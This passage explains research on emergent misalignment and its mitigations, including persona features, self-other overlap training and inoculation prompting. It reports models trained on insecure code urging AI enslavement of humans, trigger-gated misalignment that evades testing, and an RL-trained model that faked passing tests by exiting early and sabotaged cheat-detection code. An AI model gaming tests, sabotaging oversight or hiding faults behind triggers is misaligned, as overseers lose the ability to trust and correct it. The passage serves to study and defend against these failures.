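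On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some of these answers recommended harmful acts, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure is not typical.

Training on secure code did not cause misalignment, so the effect was not a general result of further training on code. Misalignment also almost disappeared when the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant, not on the code alone. Models trained to comply with harmful requests accepted such requests more often than the models trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers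 to ordinary questions.

The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present and almost none when it was absent. A fault learned in training can therefore affect many topics but appear only with one kind of prompt, and a test without the marker would miss it.

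#### Persona features

OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation later in 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on harmful or incorrect answers, and looked for features that had become more active. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening it in the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. Training the misaligned models further on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored the original behaviour.

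On this account, the model had learned from its original training text to represent different kinds of speaker. Insecure code offered without warning is typical of a malicious or careless speaker, so training that makes such code more likely also strengthens the representation of that speaker, which affects answers on every topic. The interventions are good evidence that the feature is a cause, but not that it is the only one. The researchers chose the feature's name by interpreting the texts that activate it.

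Another explanation is that training finds general harmfulness more easily than a narrow fault. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained small models on bad medical advice and other narrow faults, with similar results. A model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine if training also penalised changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, it learned to be harmful in general, which reduced the training error more for a given change in the weights. They also found that removing a single direction, taken from one misaligned model, reduced misalignment in models trained on different data.

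These explanations are compatible. General harmfulness may be easy to learn because the model already has an internal feature for it. The second explanation adds a reason why training uses that feature even when a narrower solution exists. That reason applies whether the feature represents a character or a general tendency to give harmful answers.

#### Cheating on tests

Betley and colleagues chose their faulty examples deliberately, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it had used in real training. The researchers first told a model about ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on unrelated tests of misalignment also rose. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating,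 it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. Apparently, the training led the model to treat the two kinds of situation differently and corrected the fault only in conversations. This experiment is closer to practice than the insecure-code experiment, though the researchers gave the model knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that were easy to exploit.

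#### Merging or a shared readout

The model still represents the difference between a coding request and a question about ruling the world, since it answers each on its own topic. But the two stimuli share one feature, and the later layers use that feature in both cases.

In a simplified version, let the three coordinates of a representation stand for coding, conversation and the character the model is playing. A coding request is (1, 0, 1) and a question in conversation is (0, 1, 1). A linear readout with weights starting at zero determines how harmful the answer is. If training raises the output for the coding request to 1, gradient descent gives the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the output for the conversational question also rises to 0.5. Training doesn't change the two representations, which are still 1.41 apart.

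In a real model, training can also change the representations. In the persona experiments, a shared internal feature became more active, so the change began before the final readout. But prompts that share a more active feature haven't necessarily moved closer together in other respects. Emergent misalignment is best described as a shared cause of behaviour, with at most partial merging. It also differs from goal misgeneralization in small agents, where the reward was correct. In emergent misalignment, the training rewarded a fault, which then spread further than expected.

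### Bringing self and other closer

In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio proposed *self-other overlap* training, which aims to reduce deception by making a model's representations of itself and of others more alike. Deceiving someone requires a model to treat what it knows or wants differently from what it leads that person to believe.

They wrote pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they concern the model or another person. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and trained the model to reduce the squared distance

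‖a(self) − a(other)‖²

where a is the pattern of activations. The objective contains no examples of honest answers. In the main test, a would-be burglar asks which of two rooms to enter, and the model has been told to protect the expensive object in one of them. Pointing to the other room counts as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
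| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability fell slightly in the two larger models, and the researchers saw no loss in the smallest.

These are large effects, but the test may overstate how well the method works. A model asked which room it would enter to get the expensive object would name the room that contains the object. If training makes the burglar's question resemble that one, the model will name the same room, which is also the honest answer. It may have learned to answer for others as it would for itself, without becoming more honest. A better test would use cases where the honest answer to someone else differs from the model's answer for itself, such as when the two have different goals. Most of the published evidence also comes from the group that developed the method.

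Complete merging would be harmful. A model that couldn't distinguish itself from a user couldn't respect a preference it didn't share, or explain something the user didn't know. The training avoids this only because it brings activations closer at one layer, while information distinguishing "you" from "Bob" can still reach later layers by other routes. This keeps the model useful, but a capable model could still use the distinction to deceive, even if the distance at the chosen layer is small.

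### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues' control with the security class suggested the opposite approach of explaining a fault in the prompt to stop it from spreading. Two groups, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, developed this into *inoculation prompting* in October 2025. During training, the researchers use a prompt to request the unwanted behaviour, for example by describing the assistant as malicious, but leave the faulty answers unchanged. They then test the model without that prompt.

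Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in all-capitals Spanish. They told the model in the training prompt that the assistant always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the trained model still wrote in capitals but mostly answered in English. The same technique reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Wichers and colleagues used it on models that learned to write code that passes only the given tests, and on others that learned to agree with users' mistakes. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better.

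In Anthropic's work on cheating in reinforcement learning, adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced the model's misalignment on other tests by 75–90%, though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. This is valuable confirmation because the model produced its own answers during training instead of copying a fixed set. Anthropic said it had begun to use the technique in training Claude.

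The likely explanation resembles blocking in animal learning. The earlier example can be extended with a fourth coordinate, which is 1 when the prompt asks for malicious answers. Since the model already tends to follow such requests, this coordinate might start with a weight of 0.9. A coding request with the prompt is then (1, 0, 1, 1), and its output starts at 0.9. Only 0.1 remains to be learned, and gradient descent spreads it equally over three weights. Without the prompt, the output for the conversational question rises by only 0.033, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example.

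The main side effect of inoculation is that the model becomes a little more willing to misbehave when asked. In the example, the weight on the malicious prompt rises from 0.9 to 0.933. A suitable prompt can still bring out the behaviour, much as the marker did in Betley and colleagues' experiment, and an ordinary prompt that resembles the training prompt might do so by accident. Developers also have to know what the fault is before they can describe it. If they can identify the faulty examples individually, removing them is safer, so the technique is most useful when they know that training will reward some kind of fault but can't find every instance.
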